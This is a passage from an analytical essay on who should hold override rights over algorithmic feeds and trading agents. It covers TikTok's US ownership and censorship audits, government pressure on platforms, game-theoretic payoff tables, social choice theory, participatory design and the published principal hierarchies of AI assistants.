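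Outsiders can check the first condition fairly easily, because the law counts a stake of 20 per cent or more held by owners from an adversary country as control, and ByteDance holds just under that. The second is much harder. Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* cites a December memo in which TikTok's chief executive indicated that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property in the algorithm and license it to the venture for a fee. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, point out that the licence could forbid the venture from removing content controls that China requires, and that retraining might not remove every bias built into the original algorithm. They want the venture to publish the licence terms and let independent researchers test the recommender.

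In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal employees could use the app on government phones. Its evidence about the retraining came from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. In October Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026) relayed a Politico investigation, which found that American staff still worked regularly with ByteDance's international teams, including on moderation, but found no proof that Chinese officials were controlling recommendations. Kommersant's *The Information* reports that TikTok is due to answer questions about Chinese influence on its algorithm at a congressional round table on 15 December, after pulling out of a similar event in August.

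The sale also raised the possibility of influence from Washington. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, is a close ally of Trump. When Trump approved the plan, he said he would make the feed entirely "MAGA-related" if he could, but added that it would treat every group fairly. The law professor Anupam Chander argues in KIOS's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) that the law effectively let the president select the owners, so the new company has to show it isn't biased in his favour.

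### Did the new owners suppress political videos?

Within days of the handover, users said TikTok was hiding videos about immigration raids, the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Alex Pretti, a protester whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. Some couldn't send the word "Epstein" in private messages. California's governor called for an investigation. TikTok confirmed it had serious technical problems, and Oracle blamed a power cut at a data centre during a winter storm, NPR reported.

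In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics tested the claims about public videos. They counted posts containing political keywords such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", and compared them with posts about recipes and the Oscars. Posts on every topic dropped almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the outage, and views fell and recovered in the same way. If the new owners had been suppressing politics, the political posts should have fallen further than the others.

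This is good evidence against a large, crude purge, but a keyword count can't distinguish a post that praises Trump from one that attacks him. If TikTok had hidden some critical posts and promoted friendly ones, the totals might have looked normal. The academics also had no access to private messages, so they couldn't investigate the blocked word.

In a later audit, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) measured the two sides separately. In April 2026, they checked the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour. Views per follower did not differ significantly between pro- and anti-Trump accounts, or between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian ones.

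The audit could have missed a fairly large effect, though. Ibrahim and Girmay paired accounts from opposite sides and measured the gap between the shares of pairs that each side won. The gap for Trump was 0.08, or roughly 54 wins in 100 for the pro-Trump side. But that comparison included only 31 accounts, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran up to 0.49, so the data are compatible with the pro-Trump side winning almost three-quarters of the pairs. They had too few accounts to say anything about immigration enforcement, one of the main subjects of the January complaints. They also had no data from before the handover, and their test would not have detected a feed that buried both sides equally.

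Their work also gives a reason to distrust some of the louder accusations. They randomly shuffled the accounts' political labels thousands of times, which removed any real bias, and repeated the comparison each time. When they treated each hourly view count as separate evidence, they still found a "significant" bias 95 per cent of the time. When they compared whole accounts, they found one only 4 per cent of the time. Good Authority warns that careless accusations could do harm, because a company that expects to be accused of favouring the government whatever it does has less to lose by doing so.

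### Pressure without an order

Officials can also influence a feed without passing a law or issuing an order. The main American case on this is *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to act against posts about Covid-19 and elections. Emails in the case show that White House staff made persistent and sometimes angry demands. In July 2021 President Joe Biden said that platforms were "killing people" with vaccine misinformation, and a few days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing the platforms' legal protection under Section 230.

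The users alleged that this pressure had led platforms to restrict their posts. The court ruled, six to three, that they had no standing to bring the case because they hadn't shown enough of a link between the officials' conduct and their own injury. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one user had shown a sufficient link and that the officials had coerced Facebook. The majority did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, or when persuading platforms becomes coercing them.

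The two main US parties have since exchanged some of their complaints. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in August 2024 that the Biden administration had pressed Meta for months to remove Covid-19 posts, including jokes. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible action to protect public health and that companies made their own choices. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order against federal censorship that accused the Biden administration of coercing platforms.

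In October 2025, however, Bondi announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after her department demanded it. Later that month she said Facebook had removed a large group for reporting such sightings in Chicago after the department contacted the company. Bondi said the tools put agents in danger. Meta said the group had broken its rules on coordinated harm. ICEBlock's developer said the app was protected speech and sued. Bondi publicised the requests and removals herself, so they are documented. As in *Murthy*, the dispute is about whether the companies would have acted anyway.

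Some informal contact is useful. Health officials may know that a rumour is false before a platform does, and police may know of a threat to someone's life. A company can also refuse a request, as Facebook did with some of the White House's in 2021, but refusing is harder when the official asking can hurt the company.

### How a power to punish becomes a power to steer

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a regulator will fine it $1 billion for an addictive design. The company believes the regulator would drop the case if it demoted posts critical of the government. Demoting them would save the company $200 million on average, so it gains if the lost engagement costs less than that. On paper the regulator has only a stop right, but in practice it has traded that right for a say in the ranking. Users are left with both the addictive design and a ranking that now favours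 the government.

The Supreme Court considered a bargain like this in *NRA v. Vullo*, a month before *Murthy*. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that the regulator had violated the First Amendment if the allegation was true.

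A politician can put pressure on a company without stating the terms so openly. In 2024 Trump threatened Zuckerberg with prison if he interfered in that year's election. In January 2025 Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump said, "Probably." Zuckerberg said Meta was making the change because fact-checkers had been politically biased and its moderation made too many mistakes. Both explanations could be partly true, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered.

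The stock market's automatic halts leave no room for such a trade, because they apply regardless of who is selling or what the sellers have said about the president. The trade becomes possible when an official can choose whether to punish a company and the company can quietly offer something in return. A feed's owner can make such an offer because it can change the feed's ranking without telling anyone.

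### Courts, published criteria and appeals

Defenders of public control can reply that democracies limit officials' use of this power. Legislators publish the criteria, courts check that officials follow them, and a company that loses can appeal.

Published criteria help when they are specific. Anyone can compare ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake with the legal threshold of 20 per cent. China also publishes its criteria, but a company has no way to prove that it has done enough to uphold "mainstream value orientations". The American ban on cooperation over the algorithm is more precise, yet it depends on the president's determination and on facts that the public can't see.

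The Supreme Court did limit the government in the TikTok case. It tested the law against the First Amendment and avoided approving control over content as a reason for it. But its judgment could not ensure that the president enforced the law evenly, and companies that benefit from a reprieve have no reason to challenge the reprieve. Courts are a much weaker check in China, because they answer to the Communist Party and the 2022 rules contain no appeal procedure of their own.

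An appeal also needs a decision to appeal against, and informal pressure may not produce one. When the European Commission fines a company, it gives written reasons and the company can challenge the fine in court, though the vague wording of the duties leaves room to bargain beforehand. After a phone call from an official, the only visible result may be that some posts reach fewer people. The company knows why but may keep quiet to stay on good terms with the government. The people who wrote the posts are in the same position as the users in *Murthy*, who could not prove the link between government pressure and the restrictions on their posts.

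A public log of officials' requests to platforms, with a short delay for genuine emergencies, would give such users some of the evidence they lack. The log would not include threats that officials make in speeches or leave unspoken. Detecting the effects of those threats would require access to the recommender, which MacCarthy and Schonander want researchers to have at TikTok.

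## Dividing override rights between owner, users and public

A government that can steer a feed may steer it for its own benefit, as an owner may, and users may ask for a feed that harms other people. Giving any one of them the whole override therefore leaves somebody exposed. But an override consists of several jobs, and different parties can do them:

- stopping a system, or forbidding one of its policies
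- steering it, by choosing the policy it follows
- seeing the evidence of what it does
- carrying out a change
- checking that the change happened

On most feeds the owner does nearly all of this.

### Crossing out and choosing

A party with a stop right can rule out possible policies for a feed, and a party with a steering right picks from those that remain. The feed also needs a fallback policy that nobody can rule out, which in the three-policy example is the chronological feed.

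A regulator needs to know less to stop an optimiser from doing one thing than to make it do another. To forbid maximum engagement (A), the regulator needs to know that A does too much harm. To order the balanced feed (B), it also needs to know that B is possible and that nothing better is available, and perhaps only the owner's engineers know that.

A stop right also seems safer in the wrong hands, because blocking good policies doesn't force anyone to adopt a bad one, but that depends on how much discretion its holder has. To test this, the table adds policy D, a feed that promotes posts friendly to the ruling party. A captured public body, one that serves a private or party interest instead of the public, wants D.

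| Policy | Owner | User | Others | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chronological feed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: maximum engagement | 5 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| B: balanced | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| C: what users ask for | 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 |
| D: what the captured body wants | 1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

### The same feed under seven divisions

| Who steers | Who can stop a policy | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Owner | Nobody else | A | 1 |
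| Users | Nobody else | C | 1 |
| Owner or users | A public body, if harm to others exceeds 2 | B | 5 |
| Owner | Users, who all switch off a feed that is bad for them | B | 5 |
| Captured public body | Nobody else | D | −4 |
| Owner | Captured public body, if harm to others exceeds 2 | B | 5 |
| Owner | Captured public body, for any reason | D | −4 |

A rule against harming others by more than 2 removes A, C and D. That leaves B and the chronological feed, and both the owner and the users prefer B, so it doesn't matter which of them chooses. The rule raises the total only because the owner responds by choosing B. If the owner turned off its ranking instead, the total would fall from 1 to 0, although people outside the feed would still avoid a loss of 3.

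Users can also get B without a public rule if they all switch to the chronological feed whenever the ranked one makes them worse off. A then earns the owner nothing, so the owner offers B. In practice, many users never touch the switch. If a share s of users would leave A, the owner earns 5 × (1 − s) from A, which is more than the 3 it earns from B as long as s is below 40 per cent. Switching also leads to B only if the owner prefers B to C. If C were worth 4 to the owner instead of 2, the owner and users would both choose C, even though it causes a loss of 4 to others, who have no say.

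A captured body with a steering right orders D. If it has only a stop right under the published rule, it can't block B, because B does others no harm. But if it can stop any policy for any reason, it can threaten to block everything except D and the chronological feed. The owner gets 1 from D and 0 from the chronological feed, so it runs D. The body can therefore use an unrestricted stop right to steer the owner to any policy that gives the owner more than 0. If the owner got -1 from D, the threat would fail, because the owner would do better to turn off its ranking.

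A right of appeal weakens the threat. If the owner can run B after winning, it will refuse D when its chance of winning is above one in three, because B is worth 3 to it and D is worth 1. If appealing reduces its payoff by 1, the chance must be above two in three. A right of appeal therefore protects users from a captured regulator only if courts are quick and cheap enough for the owner to use them.

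The published rule has a gap too, because the body can decline to enforce it, much as the American president let TikTok operate for a year after the deadline for its sale. The body could let the owner run A in return for a favour. Letting other people ask a court to enforce the rule would help.

### Harms that no rule foresaw

The case for some discretion is that lawmakers can't list every harm in advance, just as a contract can't cover everything a feed might do. If a ranker starts spreading a dangerous new challenge among children, a year is too long to wait for a rule.

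A short emergency stop would let a public body act quickly without giving it much leverage over the owner. Suppose the payoffs are per year and the body can block a feed for two weeks on its own judgment but needs a court's approval to continue. An owner that refuses D and loses two weeks of B still earns 3 × 50/52 = 2.88, compared with 1 from D. The body would have to block the feed for more than eight months of the year before the owner would earn more by accepting D. To keep the body's leverage small, the law would also have to prevent it from issuing consecutive two-week orders.

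### What the numbers take for granted

The exercise assumes that the fallback, a chronological feed, is acceptable, but Facebook's 2020 experiment with such a feed gives some reason to doubt this. If the chronological feed's harm to others were 2.5, the rule would forbid it along with A, C and D. If B then turned out to be harmful, the regulator would have no safe fallback. For some feeds, a better fallback might be the last version of the ranker that passed an inspection.

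The exercise also assumes that somebody can measure harm to others, at least roughly. A does 3 units of harm and the limit is 2, so the regulator will allow A if it underestimates the harm by 1 or more. It will wrongly forbid B only if it overestimates B's harm by more than 2. A threshold can therefore work with fairly poor measurements when the bad policies do much more harm than the good ones.

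In practice, policies can differ only slightly, so the owner can choose one just within the limit. Suppose it designs a milder version of A that gives it 4.5, harms users by 1 and others by 1.9. The rule permits this feed and the owner prefers it to B, though the total payoff is only 1.6. A charge of 1 per unit of harm to others would cut the owner's payoff from this version to 2.6, below the 3 it gets from B. But the regulator needs a decent estimate of harm at every level to apply a charge, whereas to enforce a limit it only needs to know whether a policy exceeds it.

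The totals give equal weight to each unit of gain, whoever receives it. Someone who thinks an owner's profit matters less than a child's sleep would probably set the limit lower.

### Why a right without information does little

A public body can have a clear legal right to block a policy and still leave almost every decision to the company. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why with a model of a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one. The boss can always overrule him, but if she hasn't studied the projects, she can't tell which ones would be very bad for her. She therefore does better to accept his recommendation, as long as their interests overlap enough. In the terms introduced earlier, she keeps formal authority but he has real authority.

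The model applies fairly directly to a regulator and a company. Let p be the chance that the regulator learns what each policy would do, and c the chance that the company does. The regulator's favourite policy is worth B to it, and the company's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Leaving out the cost of learning, the regulator can expect

p × B + (1 − p) × c × α × B

Suppose B is 10, c is 0.9 and α is 0.3. A regulator with a 10 per cent chance of being informed can expect 1 + 2.43 = 3.43, and the company gets its way 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. If the regulator's chance of being informed rises to 50 per cent while its legal powers stay the same, it can expect 6.35 and the company gets its way 45 per cent of the time.

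In this version of the model, the company's favourite option is still worth something to the regulator. That may not be true for people outside a feed, who lose 3 under A. A regulator that expects the company's proposals to do harm can reject them and insist on the fallback. A stop right still has some value if the regulator can't tell A from B, but it then has to block both or neither, and if it blocks B, the owner and users lose 5 between them.

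Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority towards the subordinate, and regulators of feeds face most of them. The boss may have too many subordinates to supervise, or too little time before a decision. Having several bosses also weakens control, because each gets only part of the benefit of intervening. Suppose an investigation would cost $4 million and prevent $6 million of harm. A single regulator would pay for it, but if three regulators each stood to gain $2 million, none would do so alone. Requiring all of them to agree makes it even harder to intervene. Dividing an override can therefore weaken it, unless each right has one holder who can use it without the others' consent.

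The model also gives a reason to let the owner steer. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Feed engineers may likewise look less hard for something like B if a regulator is likely to replace whatever they propose. A published limit discourages them less, because they know in advance which proposals will be allowed.

Sharing information causes a similar difficulty. Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's may share less with a boss who has formal authority, for fear of how the boss will use the information. Likewise, a company that expects a regulator to use its research against it has a reason not to do that research. Regulators and independent researchers therefore need access to raw data and the ability to run their own tests, as well as copies of the studies the company chooses to finish.

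### Adding up what everyone wants

Some researchers have asked whether a machine could weigh everyone's wishes itself, which might reduce the need for overrides. In an assistance game, such as the off-switch game, a machine helps a person while learning what she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to one machine that serves many people with different preferences and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. In the three-policy example, such a machine would choose B.

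But people can gain by exaggerating. If the owner tells the machine that A is worth 10 instead of 5, A's total rises to 6 and beats B's 5. Users could retaliate by claiming that A is worth −20 to them. Gibbard's theorem shows that this problem applies to any procedure, numerical or not, that doesn't use chance and can produce three or more outcomes. Under any such procedure, either one person controls the outcome or someone will sometimes have a reason to act strategically instead of honestly.

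Fickinger and colleagues get around the theorem by having people first do work that benefits them, from which the machine infers their preferences. Anyone who misleads the machine therefore gives up some of that benefit. Suppose a user spends ten evenings choosing her own posts, and each evening is worth 2 to her if she follows her real taste and 1 if she fakes another. She would lose 10 by misleading the machine, so she will do it only if it would gain her more than that later. Under the right conditions, honesty is everyone's best strategy whatever the others do, and no single person controls the result.

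This is a clever solution, but it fits a feed badly. The machine would learn from behaviour on the feed, so it could not learn about losses to people who don't use it. An owner who prefers A also has no reason to install a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs.

Voting avoids exaggerated numbers because each party only ranks the options. If the owner, the users and the others have one vote each, B beats C with the votes of the owner and the others, and beats A with the votes of the users and the others. However, in the earlier example of shaped preferences, the users rate A at about 4 after eight months on it, above C at 3 and B at 2. They then vote with the owner, and A beats both alternatives, although the others still lose 3. A rule that limits harm to others would still forbid A.

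Votes don't always produce a winner either. If three groups rank the policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is general. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

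- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides.

Developers of language models face the same limits when they train a model on the judgments of many people who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys this research, including conditions under which training methods provably violate properties that a fair way of combining judgments should have. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue for using the theory of voting and collective decisions to handle such disagreement.

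This kind of theory can help identify a method's flaws, but it can't provide a neutral method. Engagement ranking already combines people's preferences, but rather crudely. If a ranker learns equally from every click, someone who clicks 200 times a day has twenty times as much influence as someone who clicks ten times. People who have left have no influence.

Gibbard's theorem still applies when override rights are divided. If the limit on harm is 2, an owner who has to report its own feed's harm will want to report 1.9, even if the true figure is higher. Having someone else measure the harm removes the owner's opportunity to misreport it, though that party may have interests too.

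### Bringing people into the design

Most user controls let people adjust a system after its owner has designed it. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) want users, creators and other affected people to help design recommenders from the start. They write that designers usually have an idea, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then run a live trial measuring clicks, purchases or time. Users mostly take part as test subjects, and the designers decide what counts as a good result.

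Participatory design began with Scandinavian trade unions, which wanted workers to have a say in the technology they used. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a scale of participation. At the weakest level, consultation, designers ask people for their opinions. Involvement gives people more opportunity to contribute to decisions, and participation lets them guide the process and even set the agenda. In co-production, the strongest level, they have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes.

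With a music recommender, for example, listeners may want to hear about new releases, artists may want the system to stop favouring their old hits, and the company needs to make a profit. They would work out together which data the system uses, how it ranks songs and which measurements would show that it works. Under full co-production, users and other participants would have as much authority as the designers to decide whether the finished system should go live. This would give them a right to stop the system before it had done any harm.

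Few teams have tried anything like this on a recommender. Ekstrand and colleagues mention an early attempt to co-design a recommender's explanations, in which different groups needed very different things from them. They also cite criticism of AI projects that hold a single workshop and call it participation. Much of the method still needs inventing, because the measurements are difficult even for specialists and some harms don't show up in any one person's recommendations. Ekstrand and colleagues expect to begin with small systems that have a clear purpose.

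OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a larger exercise, though it concerned an AI assistant, not a recommender. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its existing rules, and it made some changes where they didn't. This is closest to consultation on the scale above, because OpenAI decided which changes to make.

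A workshop probably couldn't run a feed with three billion users, and it is unclear why those users should accept its decisions. A panel might be better suited to helping write the public rule, especially its definition of harm. It could include people who don't use the feed, whom neither the settings menu nor the company's live trials reach. Whoever picks the panel would have considerable influence over its conclusions, so the owner shouldn't pick it alone.

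### The order of command in AI assistants

The makers of AI assistants have published orders of precedence for their principals, the parties whose instructions the models follow. OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults that they can change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the order essentially unchanged from the previous version and the hard rules more focused on dangers such as exposing private personal information. Anthropic likewise names three principals for its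 Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against them. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services if a life is at risk. These protections limit the operator much as a public rule limits a feed's owner, except that the AI company writes them and can rewrite them. They also depend on how well the models are trained to follow them, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

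### Is divided control too slow?

When a feed or a trading agent is doing harm, any one of several parties should be able to stop it without the others' consent. Requiring owners, users, regulators, auditors and courts to agree first would delay the response. The slower procedures should be kept for deciding what the system does next. Trading already works roughly like this, since a broker can reject an order without the exchange's permission.

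Suppose three parties watch the same system. Each has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a real emergency and a 2 per cent monthly chance of stopping the system by mistake, and their errors are independent.

| Who must act | Real emergencies stopped | Mistaken stops per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| One party, acting as the only guard | 70% | 2% |
| Any one of the three | 97.3% | 5.9% |
| All three together | 34.3% | 0.0008% |

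Letting the owner, the users or the public stop the optimiser independently catches almost every emergency, but it also produces nearly three times as many mistaken stops as giving that power to a single party. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a stop does. Returning to a chronological feed for an afternoon is a nuisance, but freezing an agent that is balancing a fund's risks could lose a lot of money. The parties' errors also have to be fairly independent, which was not the case when Knight Capital acted as its own broker.

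Divided control will still make steering slower, which is sometimes a loss. A company that has found a better ranker may have to wait for tests before using it. The law could reduce the delay by requiring inspection only for large changes, but the company would then have a reason to split a large change into several small ones.

### Does it blur responsibility?

When several parties can stop a system, each can blame the others for not doing so. The company can say that the auditor passed its feed, the auditor can say that it tested only what the law required, and the regulator can say that it relied on the auditor.

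One good reason to keep public steering rare is that it can weaken the owner's responsibility for harm. If a regulator orders a company to use a particular formula and the formula does harm, the company can fairly say that it did what it was told. If the regulator only forbids certain results, the company still chose the policy and remains responsible for it. The law can make this explicit by stating that an inspection doesn't protect the owner from later claims. It can also require each party to record when it learned of a problem and what it did, so that a court can later determine who failed to act.

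Some blame will still be hard to assign, for instance when many funds' agents make the same mistake at once. But leaving all the override rights with the owners wouldn't make it easier to assign, and it would prevent the exchange from halting the market.

### Who is best placed to hold each right

The tables give a workable division for a feed, where the stop right has two holders, and for a trading agent.

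**A feed**

| Right | Best-placed holder | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop it for one person | The user | She lives with the feed and can act at once | The owner hides or resets the switch, or the feed has shaped her wishes |
| Stop a policy for everyone | A public body, under a published rule and with a right of appeal | It can act for people outside the feed | Selective enforcement, or threats to use discretion |
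| Steer | The owner, within the rule, with users choosing among feeds | Its engineers know which policies are possible | It runs the most profitable feed that the rule allows |
| See the evidence | The regulator and independent researchers | A stop right is costly to use without information | They expose users' private data |
| Carry out the change | The owner's engineers | They control the servers | They make a change that alters little |
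| Check the change | An auditor whom the public body selects | The owner gains from a favourable result | It relies on the owner's data, or the owner learns to pass the tests |

**A trading agent**

| Right | Best-placed holder | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop it | The firm, the broker and the exchange, each acting alone; the regulator for misconduct | The first three can act quickly at different points in an order's path, and the regulator can investigate conduct they miss | Mistaken stops, or one company filling two of the roles |
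| Steer | The firm, with each client choosing her level of risk | The firm understands the strategy, and the client bears her own losses | The strategy profits by harming other traders |
| See the evidence | The regulator, with records from every broker and exchange | No single firm sees the whole market | It mistakes ordinary caution for collusion, or the reverse |
| Carry out the change | The firm for its strategy; the broker or exchange for a block | Each controls its own machines | A hurried repair makes the fault worse |
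| Check the change | A tester independent of the trading desk, answerable to the regulator | Traders gain from a profitable strategy whether or not it is safe | Tests on past data miss behaviour that the agent learns later |
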